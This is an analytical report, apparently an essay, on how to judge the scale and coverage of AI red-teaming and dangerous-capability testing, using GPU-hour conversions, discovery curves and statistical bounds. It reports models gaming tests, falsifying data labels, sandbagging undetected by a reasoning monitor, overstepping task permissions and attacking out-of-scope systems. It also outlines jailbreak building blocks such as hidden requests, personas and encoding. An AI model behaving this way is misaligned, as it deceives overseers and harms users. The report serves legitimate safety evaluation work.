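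The search looks much smaller beside a flagship model's training. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A hundred thousand A100s would supply 700,000 GPU-hours in seven hours. The same number of SXM H100s would do equivalent work in between two and four and a half hours, depending on whether the conversion uses arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

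Astra is a later model than the one OpenAI was testing in that search, and Brockman didn't say in that remark how long its training lasted. But a run on that scale presumably took weeks at least, so the GPT-5.6 search would have been a very small addition to it. A company with 100,000 chips could complete over 700,000 hours of computation in part of a day, while a single A100 would take about 80 years.

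The search may still be adequate, because the amount of testing a model needs has no fixed relation to the amount of training it had. The comparison is mainly useful for correcting the impression that the company must have strained its resources.

### Comparison in money

Spheron's *AI Red Teaming Infrastructure on GPU Cloud* (2026), a post by a company that rents out GPUs, lists an SXM H100 at $2.65 an hour on November 14, 2026. At that price, the 700,000 A100e hours would cost about $585,000 if converted by 16-bit arithmetic and $1.13 million if converted by bandwidth. Training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $5.6 million.

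These are retail prices for renting one chip on demand. OpenAI presumably pays less per hour because it buys or leases chips in enormous numbers. But if it has too few chips for all the work it wants to do, each hour of testing displaces other work that could be worth more than the rental price. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the staff who designed the search and fixed the problems it found.

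Even so, the order of magnitude is enough to conclude that a well-funded criminal group or a government could afford to rent the same amount of computing. Using it against OpenAI's model would be harder, because the attacker would need access through accounts that OpenAI can monitor and ban.

### From hours to tokens and attempts

An attacker doesn't experience GPU-hours. What matters to someone trying to break a model is how many times they can try and how long each try can last, so it helps to turn the hours into tokens and then into attempts:

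tokens = total operations / (2 × active parameters)

The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, and in many recent models they are a small part of the total. In gpt-oss-120b, each main processing block contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only four of them. Only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active. Using the total in the formula would underestimate the number of tokens by a factor of about 23.

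If GPT-5.6's 700,000 hours all went to a target model with 100 billion active parameters, running at 10 per cent utilisation, they supplied 7.9 × 10²² operations. The parameter count and utilisation are assumptions, and OpenAI gives neither alongside its figure. At 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the total is about 400 billion tokens, enough for some 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each or about 200,000 attempts of 2 million tokens each.

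Both lengths are realistic, for different kinds of attack. Ten thousand tokens would cover a short conversation with a model that reasons before it answers, though that figure may be low. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, at its highest reasoning setting, used an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. Two million tokens would suit a long task with tools, such as OpenAI's CyberGym runs, which involve hundreds of tool calls. For example, 400 calls at 5,000 tokens each would use two million tokens.

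The next table varies the assumptions, and every row starts from the same 700,000 hours.

| Utilisation | Active parameters | Tokens | Attempts of 10,000 tokens | Attempts of 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 billion | 390 billion | 39 million | 197,000 |
| 40% | 100 billion | 1.6 trillion | 157 million | 786,000 |
| 0.65% | 100 billion | 26 billion | 2.6 million | 13,000 |
| 10% | 5.1 billion | 7.7 trillion | 770 million | 3.9 million |
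| 10% | 1 trillion | 39 billion | 3.9 million | 20,000 |

The 0.65 per cent row is for A100s that generate text for one conversation at a time, with 16-bit parameters, and are limited by memory bandwidth. To reach 10 per cent, they have to serve at least 15 conversations together. A mixture-of-experts model requires more, because different conversations use different experts and the chips have to read more of the parameters on each pass. A large company should easily reach 10 per cent when it runs thousands of short attacks in parallel, but it may fall short when each attack is a long task that repeatedly pauses to use tools.

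For a given attempt length, the number of attempts differs by a factor of about 300 across the rows. Across both lengths, it ranges from 13,000 to 770 million. A reader can narrow this range by ruling out unlikely combinations, such as a flagship model with 5.1 billion active parameters, but can't determine even the order of magnitude from the published hours alone.

The estimate also falls if attackers and graders used part of the total. In the invented campaign described earlier, the target accounted for a third of the search computing. At that share, the estimate would fall from 39 million short attempts to 13 million. The Astra figure includes only the target's computing, so it does not need this adjustment. Under the same assumptions about model size and utilisation, its 200,000 hours would cover about 11 million short attempts or 56,000 long ones.

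If OpenAI derived the 200,000 hours from records of how much text Astra processed, it already had a token count, which needs little interpretation, and converted it into a figure that is much harder to interpret.

Dividing the rental cost by the number of attempts gives a price per attempt. At a rental cost of $585,000, a short attempt costs about 1.5 cents and a long one about $3. These prices depend on every assumption above, but a reader can compare them with an attacker's budget.

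### Units that survive a change of hardware

When a company replaces its chips, it can still use tokens, attempts and money as measures, but not GPU-hours, even if it converts them. Each of the three usable measures is incomplete.

The number of tokens does not depend on which chip produces them, but it also does not reflect the size of the model. A token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 20 times as much computing as one from gpt-oss-120b. A total may also combine tokens the model read with tokens it wrote, although reading a token usually takes much less computing. In a long conversation, the same early messages go back into the model at every turn, and a company could count them once or every time. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. The gpt-oss models use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and a model with a smaller vocabulary would typically need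 more tokens for the same page.

A company can add up work on different chips, paid testers and outside contractors by converting it all to money, but prices change. Spheron's post puts an eight-hour campaign with three open-source testing tools at $30.56, using rates from May 7, 2026. If that campaign kept one H100 and one smaller L40S chip running throughout, it would cost $28.88 at the November rates. That 5 per cent drop in six months is minor, but over several years, and with faster chips, the same budget can buy many times more testing. A cost figure therefore needs a date, and readers need to know whether it uses market prices or the company's internal ones.

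Counting attempts comes closest to measuring what an attacker does. OpenAI already counts them in some tests. The prompt-injection results it added to the GPT-5.6 card in August are successful attacks divided by queries to the defending model. But a count of attempts doesn't show how long each one was, how much reasoning the model was allowed, or whether the attempts differed or repeated one idea.

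Developers often leave out settings of this kind. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published evaluation results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the maximum number of tokens or the use of reasoning. Where a developer and an outside party had both published results for the same evaluation, the developers reported none of the settings and the outside parties reported 16.6 per cent.

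These were mostly benchmark scores, but the same omission would matter more in a statement about effort, because an attempt's length determines how much work it represents. Assuming 100 billion active parameters and 10 per cent utilisation, 200,000 attempts could account for all of OpenAI's 700,000 hours if each used 2 million tokens, or about half a per cent of those hours if each used 10,000.

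## Judging what the testing covered

A company that made 39 million attempts may have made only slight variations of one request, so judging coverage means finding out what the testers did. When testers attack safeguards, coverage means how many kinds of request, attack and situation they tried, while in tests for dangerous capabilities it means how hard they worked to get the model's best performance on each task.

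### Breadth in safeguard testing

Testers can vary the risk domain, the language, the tools the model may use, the length of the conversation and the kind of attack. Three domains, ten languages, two tool settings, three lengths and twenty kinds of attack make 3,600 combinations. The earlier conversion put GPT-5.6's 700,000 hours at roughly 39 million short attempts or 200,000 long ones. Spread evenly, that is over 10,000 short attempts per combination, or about 55 long ones. The hours could have been enough for a broad search, but automated attackers concentrate on whatever has worked so far, and a company may leave out a whole dimension. For example, OpenAI doesn't break down its jailbreak results by language for GPT-5.6 or for Astra.

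A test result can change completely when only the risk domain changes. For the Astra card, OpenAI assembled fixed sets of jailbreak prompts in five categories and recorded how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
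| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of the cyber attacks but only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology attacks. A tester who had only the cyber prompts would have missed the much weaker category. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cyber result runs from 53.9 to 64.1 per cent, which suggests a set of about 400 prompts. Using a hundred times as many cyber prompts would shrink that interval from ten percentage points to one, but it would not show how often the model refuses biology attacks.

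One model's pattern of scores across categories is also a poor guide to another's. Cybersecurity was GPT-5.6 Sol's best category and Astra's worst. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than the cheaper GPT-6 Luna in four categories but lower in cybersecurity, although OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including ones it should answer.

The attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol don't mean that it would have helped 94 per cent of people who asked about dangerous biology. The attackers may also have found a better trick for biology than for cybersecurity, which could explain part of the gap between the two.

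The tests also left out the production safeguards, and GPT-5.6's monitoring system was better at catching high-risk biology examples than cyber ones. The gap between biology and cyber may therefore have been much smaller for the complete system than for the model alone. A reader can't combine the monitoring and refusal figures into one success rate because they come from different prompts.

### Tools, long sessions and split work

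Tools expose a model to prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tested for this with 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak search where the user is always the attacker would not find these failures.

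Longer sessions give the model more opportunities to go wrong. In late September OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, and tested whether they kept to the limits of each task over a chain of tasks. The user's permission often changed between tasks without an explicit announcement. The agents overstepped moderately in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. These were oversteps by the agent rather than jailbreaks, and much of the rise may come from having more tasks to get wrong. But a tester who used only the shorter chains would have reported less than half the rate found with the longer ones.

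An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that are each permissible. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine such steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Each conversation may contain nothing a monitor should block, so testing one conversation at a time can't find this problem, however long the testing runs. Testers would have to operate several accounts, give each a harmless-looking part of the task and check whether account-level enforcement connects them. The CyberGym runs in the GPT-5.6 campaign covered long tasks with tools, but OpenAI doesn't mention dividing a task among accounts.

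The protection may also depend on how a customer connects to the model. Alongside its safeguards against misuse, OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond what the user wanted. It doesn't apply this monitoring in one older programming interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't link the requests together or pause the work automatically. A tester who used only the ChatGPT website would not have tested either interface.

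### A million similar attempts

Repeating an attack with small changes mostly tests the same weakness again. In OpenAI's testing of Astra, only the search for new methods found working cyber jailbreaks. Millions more variations of the old methods might have found nothing, and a company that ran only those could have reported a very large testing campaign that found no jailbreaks.

OpenAI's tests of dots show how a large count can overstate the variety of the testing. In one exercise, OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks written by GPT-Red, and no attack succeeded. Each of 100 runs delivered 166 attacks and 334 harmless emails to the same agent, so the attacks were not separate trials. An agent that had spotted the first few may have become more suspicious of the rest. In a second exercise, GPT-Red refined a single email against a fresh copy of the agent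 each time and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

Human testers tried email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, often impersonating colleagues or other services. Early on, they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its instructions to the agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether the automated exercises came before or after that change, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between people and GPT-Red. But the human testers tried several routes into the agent, while the 16,600 emails all tested the same one.

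### Reading a discovery curve

A company can show whether its testers were still finding new failures by plotting a discovery curve, the number of distinct failures found against testing effort. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, because testers find the common failures early and keep finding them again. If it is still climbing when testing ends, there were more failures to find.

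A curve that flattens at the end is harder to interpret. The system may have few failures left, or the attacker may be unable to find those that remain. The best way to tell is to try a different attacker. If the new attacker quickly finds many more failures, the curve flattened because of the first attacker's limits.

The horizontal axis should show attempts or tokens rather than days, because a curve plotted against days also flattens when testing pauses. The company should mark where it changed the attacker or fixed the safeguards, since after a fix the later results come from a different system. It also has to decide what makes two failures distinct, because the curve may never flatten if every new wording counts as a new failure, and will flatten almost immediately if all cyber jailbreaks count as one.

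OpenAI doesn't say how many distinct jailbreaks it found in either the 700,000 hours on GPT-5.6 or the 200,000 on Astra, so a reader can't draw even a rough curve of jailbreaks found against hours of testing.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the slope at the end of a discovery curve from two numbers. The method is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

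chance that the next attempt shows a new kind of failure ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of attempts so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once.

This works because any one of the *N* attempts can be treated as if it came last. It would then have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other attempt had shown that kind. Exactly *f*₁ of the *N* attempts meet this condition, so an attempt picked at random has a chance of *f*₁/*N* of doing so. If the testers make their next attempt in the same way as the others, it should have about the same chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

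Suppose an attacker using varied methods makes 10,000 attempts against a model. Of these, 500 succeed, revealing 20 kinds of failure, 8 of which appear only once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is then about 8 in 10,000. Another 10,000 attempts made the same way would be expected to reveal at most about 8 new kinds, and probably fewer, because the chance falls as more are found. The table continues this invented campaign and adds a second, in which the attacker rewords a single jailbreak a million times.

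| Invented campaign | Attempts | Kinds found | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next attempt shows a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied attacker | 10,000 | 20 | 8 | 0.08% |
| Same attacker, continued | 100,000 | 34 | 5 | 0.005% |
| One jailbreak, reworded | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0 | About 0% |

Ten times as many attempts found 14 more kinds of failure, fewer than the first 10,000 attempts found. The million reworded attempts have the best score in the last column but the worst coverage. The estimate of about zero is correct for that attacker, since further rewording would probably find nothing new, but it doesn't measure what a different attack would find.

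The estimate depends on the testers sampling the same way throughout, with the same attacker, model, safeguards and grader. It also depends on how they sort failures into kinds. If the testers in the first campaign had treated all 500 successful attacks as different kinds because no two had the same wording, *f*₁ would be 500 and the estimate would be 5 per cent, over 60 times as high. A company should therefore define what counts as a kind of failure before it looks at the results.

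Hundreds of kinds of failure could remain even when the estimate is low, each too rare for this attacker to find. The estimate also doesn't measure how often the model fails, since the varied attacker succeeded on 5 per cent of its attempts, nearly always in ways the testers had already seen. When a campaign finds no failures, *f*₁ is zero and the formula gives no useful limit, so the reader needs a bound on the failure rate instead.

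### Evidence from software fuzzing

The closest well-studied comparison is fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software to make it crash. Researchers have used fuzzing since 1990 and measured how the rate of new discoveries falls as testing continues.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years' worth of processor time spent on campaigns against almost 300 open-source programs. They used two fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, with four measures of how much of each program's code the fuzzers reached and two measures of the vulnerabilities they found. More machines reached the same code proportionally faster, so twice as many machines could repeat a campaign in half the time. But an exponential increase in machines produced only a linear improvement in finding vulnerabilities and in reaching code that no input had reached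 before, even assuming that running many machines in parallel had no overhead.

A summary of the paper compares this to collecting baseball cards. The first few packs contain mostly new cards, but later packs are mostly duplicates. If, for example, finding each extra bug within a day required doubling the number of machines, finding ten extra bugs would require about a thousand times as many machines.

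Code coverage alone shows a similar slowdown. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage kept rising but followed a roughly logarithmic curve, where each doubling of the time adds about the same amount. If jailbreak searches behaved this way, and everything else were equal, 700,000 hours would find roughly 10 per cent more kinds of failure than 200,000, despite being 3.5 times as long. This is because going from one hour to 200,000 takes nearly 18 doublings, and going on to 700,000 takes fewer than two more.

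That 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that jailbreak searches follow the same curve. If they do, a company that doubles its hours without changing its methods should expect to gain little, and a new kind of attacker should impress a reader more than a large difference in hours.

### Attackers that learn

Unlike a collector buying sealed packs, an attacker such as GPT-Red can learn to pick better attacks, because its training rewards successful ones. This can distort a discovery curve in either direction. The attacker may keep reusing one reliable trick, which flattens the curve and lowers the Good–Turing estimate even though many other tricks would still work. Or it may find an idea that exposes a whole group of failures, so that a curve that had been flat for weeks starts climbing again.

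The two fuzzers in the 2020 study are not purely random either, because they keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them. Böhme has also studied what he calls residual risk, the chance that a campaign that has found no error would find one if it ran a little longer. The usual estimators put this risk too low for fuzzers that learn from their own progress, so an engineer who relies on those estimates may stop testing far too early. The problem could be worse for AI attackers, because a language model can change its whole strategy between attempts.

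The comparison with fuzzing is also weaker because a program has a finite amount of code, so a fuzzing team can report that its inputs reached, say, 60 per cent of it. Nobody has an equivalent list of everything a person might say to a language model, so a jailbreak team can report coverage only of categories it chose itself. Jailbreaks are also harder to identify than crashes, which are usually obvious, because a grader model has to judge whether an answer gave real help. The grader's mistakes are likely to appear as one-off failures, which would raise *f*₁ and make the search look less complete than it was.

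Outsiders may also search in a completely different way from the company. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute often developed its universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Even a perfect estimate of what OpenAI's own attackers would find next would not have predicted this.

### Depth in capability testing

A capability test can also miss an ability because the tester may choose the right task but stop before the model succeeds. OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could all draw out more capability.

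The simplest way to test a model more deeply is to allow it more attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the challenges in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. Astra solved 88.0 per cent in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would not have seen that it could solve nearly all of them.

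GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 55.9 per cent per attempt to 68.7 per cent over four attempts. If every challenge had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have risen to about 96 per cent, so the model must have failed many of the same challenges each time. More attempts help when a model could solve a task but happened not to. For a task the model keeps failing, the tester would learn more by changing the tools, the prompt or the length of the run.

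Longer runs can even change which of two models looks more dangerous. ExploitGym tests how many of 869 known software flaws a model can turn into working attacks, and OpenAI plotted success against the number of tokens each model produced. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol, the newer model, succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol kept improving as it produced many more tokens and reached 30.3 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol's best was 22.1 per cent.

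Running time matters in the same way. Astra's first browser exploit took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI also gave the model its highest reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 helper agents in parallel. In a separate test on an operating system, the model produced a working exploit within 12 hours. A statement that a model "could not" do something is therefore incomplete without the time, tokens, attempts and tools the tester allowed.

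### Scoring rules that change the result

Even with a generous budget, the result depends on what counts as success. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts, so METR did not consider it a robust measurement.

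A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if the tester throws out the tasks it cheated on. Each rule is defensible for some purpose. For example, a model that breaks into the test environment has shown a skill, though not the one the tester meant to measure.

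More runs would not have solved METR's problem, since they would have contained more cheating. METR instead considered other test results and reports of incidents that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute saw similar attempts to cheat in its cyber tests of the model. OpenAI says these occurred in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

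Refusals raise the same difficulty. In a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI uses an expert score of 80 per cent as a warning threshold. Astra answered 63.3 per cent correctly, but it refused many questions because of its safety training. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit, which raised the score to 90 per cent. These percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving the refusals out, as the research organisation SecureBio does in its own biology tests, would give 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent. Astra is therefore below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, but above it if they count as correct or are left out.

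A tester can avoid most of this by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its most advanced biology tests of Astra. But the helpful-only model did not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

### Problems that extra hours can't repair

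More testing reduces random error. It doesn't help when something pushes every run in the same direction.

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI looked for this awareness by replaying about 50,000 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation with new models and reading the models' reasoning. Astra showed signs of awareness in 8.83 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.56 per cent. The rate in the original work, done by several models, was 0.75 per cent.

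These rates count only awareness that a model writes out in its reasoning, and they vary a lot between tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. It had earlier found rates of 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports Apollo's warning that the lower rate isn't necessarily good news, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been just as aware but less open about it.

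A test run thousands of times can still be weak evidence about a model's alignment. In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With 10,000 runs, chance can't explain much of the difference. But OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider low rates like this substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would not have fixed the problem of the model recognising tests.

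In OpenAI's first comparison using its own simulation, which covered a slightly larger set of tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown awareness, the reduction was 57 per cent. Openly expressed awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although this check can't detect awareness that the model kept out of its reasoning.

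OpenAI also had another model try to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. It mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Making a test more realistic addresses the cause of the problem, while running an unrealistic test for more hours would not.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cyber challenges, where it sometimes attacked software projects outside the task. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the environment was simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside simulations. OpenAI says the institute was running further experiments to find out.

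The wording of the task also affected how often the behaviour appeared. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who used only the second wording could have run thousands of tests and concluded that the behaviour was very rare.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a more direct threat to capability tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, sampling each three times, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. Ten times as many samples would have measured the false score more precisely but would not have corrected it.

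When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra tried it. These experiments show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but they are not evidence that it does so unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

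Some faults are in the test itself. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. It also suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is too high, because the training data may have included information about the old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. On a new set of vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, its best success rate was 31.5 per cent. The two scores use somewhat different measures, but the new set is clearly a better test of whether the model can exploit flaws that weren't in its training data.

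OpenAI found another fault only when it read transcripts of a protein-binding test. The model was supposed to pick the proteins that would bind to a target from five candidates, without knowing how many were correct. But a setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from it that only one was correct. Every further run with that setting would have contained the same clue.

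## Estimating risk from a search that found nothing

A company may attack its finished system thousands of times and find no jailbreak. In that case, the Good–Turing estimate gives no useful upper limit on how often such attacks could succeed. A simpler calculation does, but it relies on assumptions that jailbreak searches rarely meet.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty search, set that probability to 5 per cent:

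(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the rule of three, if n attempts produce no success, the success rate is below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 attempts, that limit is 0.3 per cent. If the rate were 0.3 per cent or more, at most one search in twenty of this length would find nothing. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

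The same algebra gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A company that has tried 1,000 attacks without success therefore can't rule out that an outsider making 1,000 similar attempts would very probably succeed.

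That is the worst case the evidence allows. For a middle estimate, suppose every value of *p* was equally likely before the test. After 1,000 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is then about 50 per cent. Someone with good reason to think the system was strong would start and end with a lower estimate. To bring the worst case below 5 per cent, the company would have to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker.

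### How red-teaming breaks the assumptions

A large automated search only appears to meet that requirement easily. On the assumptions used earlier, GPT-5.6's 700,000 hours would cover about 39 million short attempts. If all of them had failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below one in 13 million. OpenAI's search did find jailbreaks, but even if it had found none, it would not have justified so low a figure.

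One reason is that the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 39 million attempts consisted of 1,000 methods, each reworded 39,000 times. If rewordings of a method nearly always fail together, the search amounts to about 1,000 attempts, and the bound is back at 0.3 per cent of methods. Attempts also aren't independent when the attacker learns from each refusal. Its last attempts may be much better than its first, so finding nothing could be stronger evidence than the rule suggests, but there is no simple correction for this.

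The attempts also have to resemble the ones real attackers will make. Nobody knows what those will be, and they change in response to events. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, an attack that used to turn up once in a million attempts may become the most common one.

The system must stay the same throughout, too, so only attempts made after the last change to the safeguards count towards *n*.

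Finally, the upper bound on the success rate assumes that the grader detects every success. If it misses a quarter of them at random, 1,000 attempts provide only as much evidence as 750 perfectly graded ones, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A search by the research nonprofit FAR.AI comes closer than most to meeting these conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by giving the model a technical manual to complete, with the request hidden in the gap. The others add a persona, claim false authority, encode the text or send a scripted follow-up. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attack templates, out of more than 100 million possible ones.

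Each template can carry any harmful request, so the researchers could test whether it was universal. They used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. They first tried every template on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried each remaining template on 24 new requests and, if it worked on at least half, on all 72. A template counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain.

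In July 2026 the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table applies the attacker's formula to these results. The last row uses the rule-of-three bound, so its figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence.

| Model | Share of random templates that are universal | Chance of finding one in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
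|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 48% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (each) | At most 0.3% | At most 3% | At most 26% | At most 95% |

The gap between the models is large, even without jailbreaks. The researchers put each of 180 undisguised technical requests to each model ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the requests, Claude Fable 5 for none, and the other two models for one each.

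The 0.3 per cent is a share of templates, though, not of messages. A template that worked on half of the biology requests would count as a failure, even though it might satisfy an attacker who needed only one answer.

Grading errors make the threshold even harder to reach. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 responses labelled by people, the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other responses. If the errors were spread evenly, a template that really worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent cut-off. To reach the cut-off, it would have to work on about 98 per cent. The bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies mostly to near-perfect templates. The graders' true miss rate for those two models is unknown, because the labelled sample contained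 no confirmed jailbreaks of any Claude or GPT model.

The researchers also tried 500 templates that an experienced red-teamer had put together from the same building blocks. 385 (77 per cent) were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46 per cent) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the combinations skilfully raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, so treating the random search as typical of real attacks would have badly underestimated the risk for both models. The red-teamer's templates found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring, but they reflect one person's judgement and aren't a random sample.

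FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters most for the two models with clean results, because adaptive attacks can be especially effective where fixed ones stop working. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June, a few weeks before FAR.AI tested it. Neither case contradicts FAR.AI's finding no universal jailbreaks in these models, because the attacks may have been of a different kind or narrower than FAR.AI's definition of universal, and the developers may have fixed them by July.

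### How much testing rare failures need

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

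They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so it takes longer to find. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

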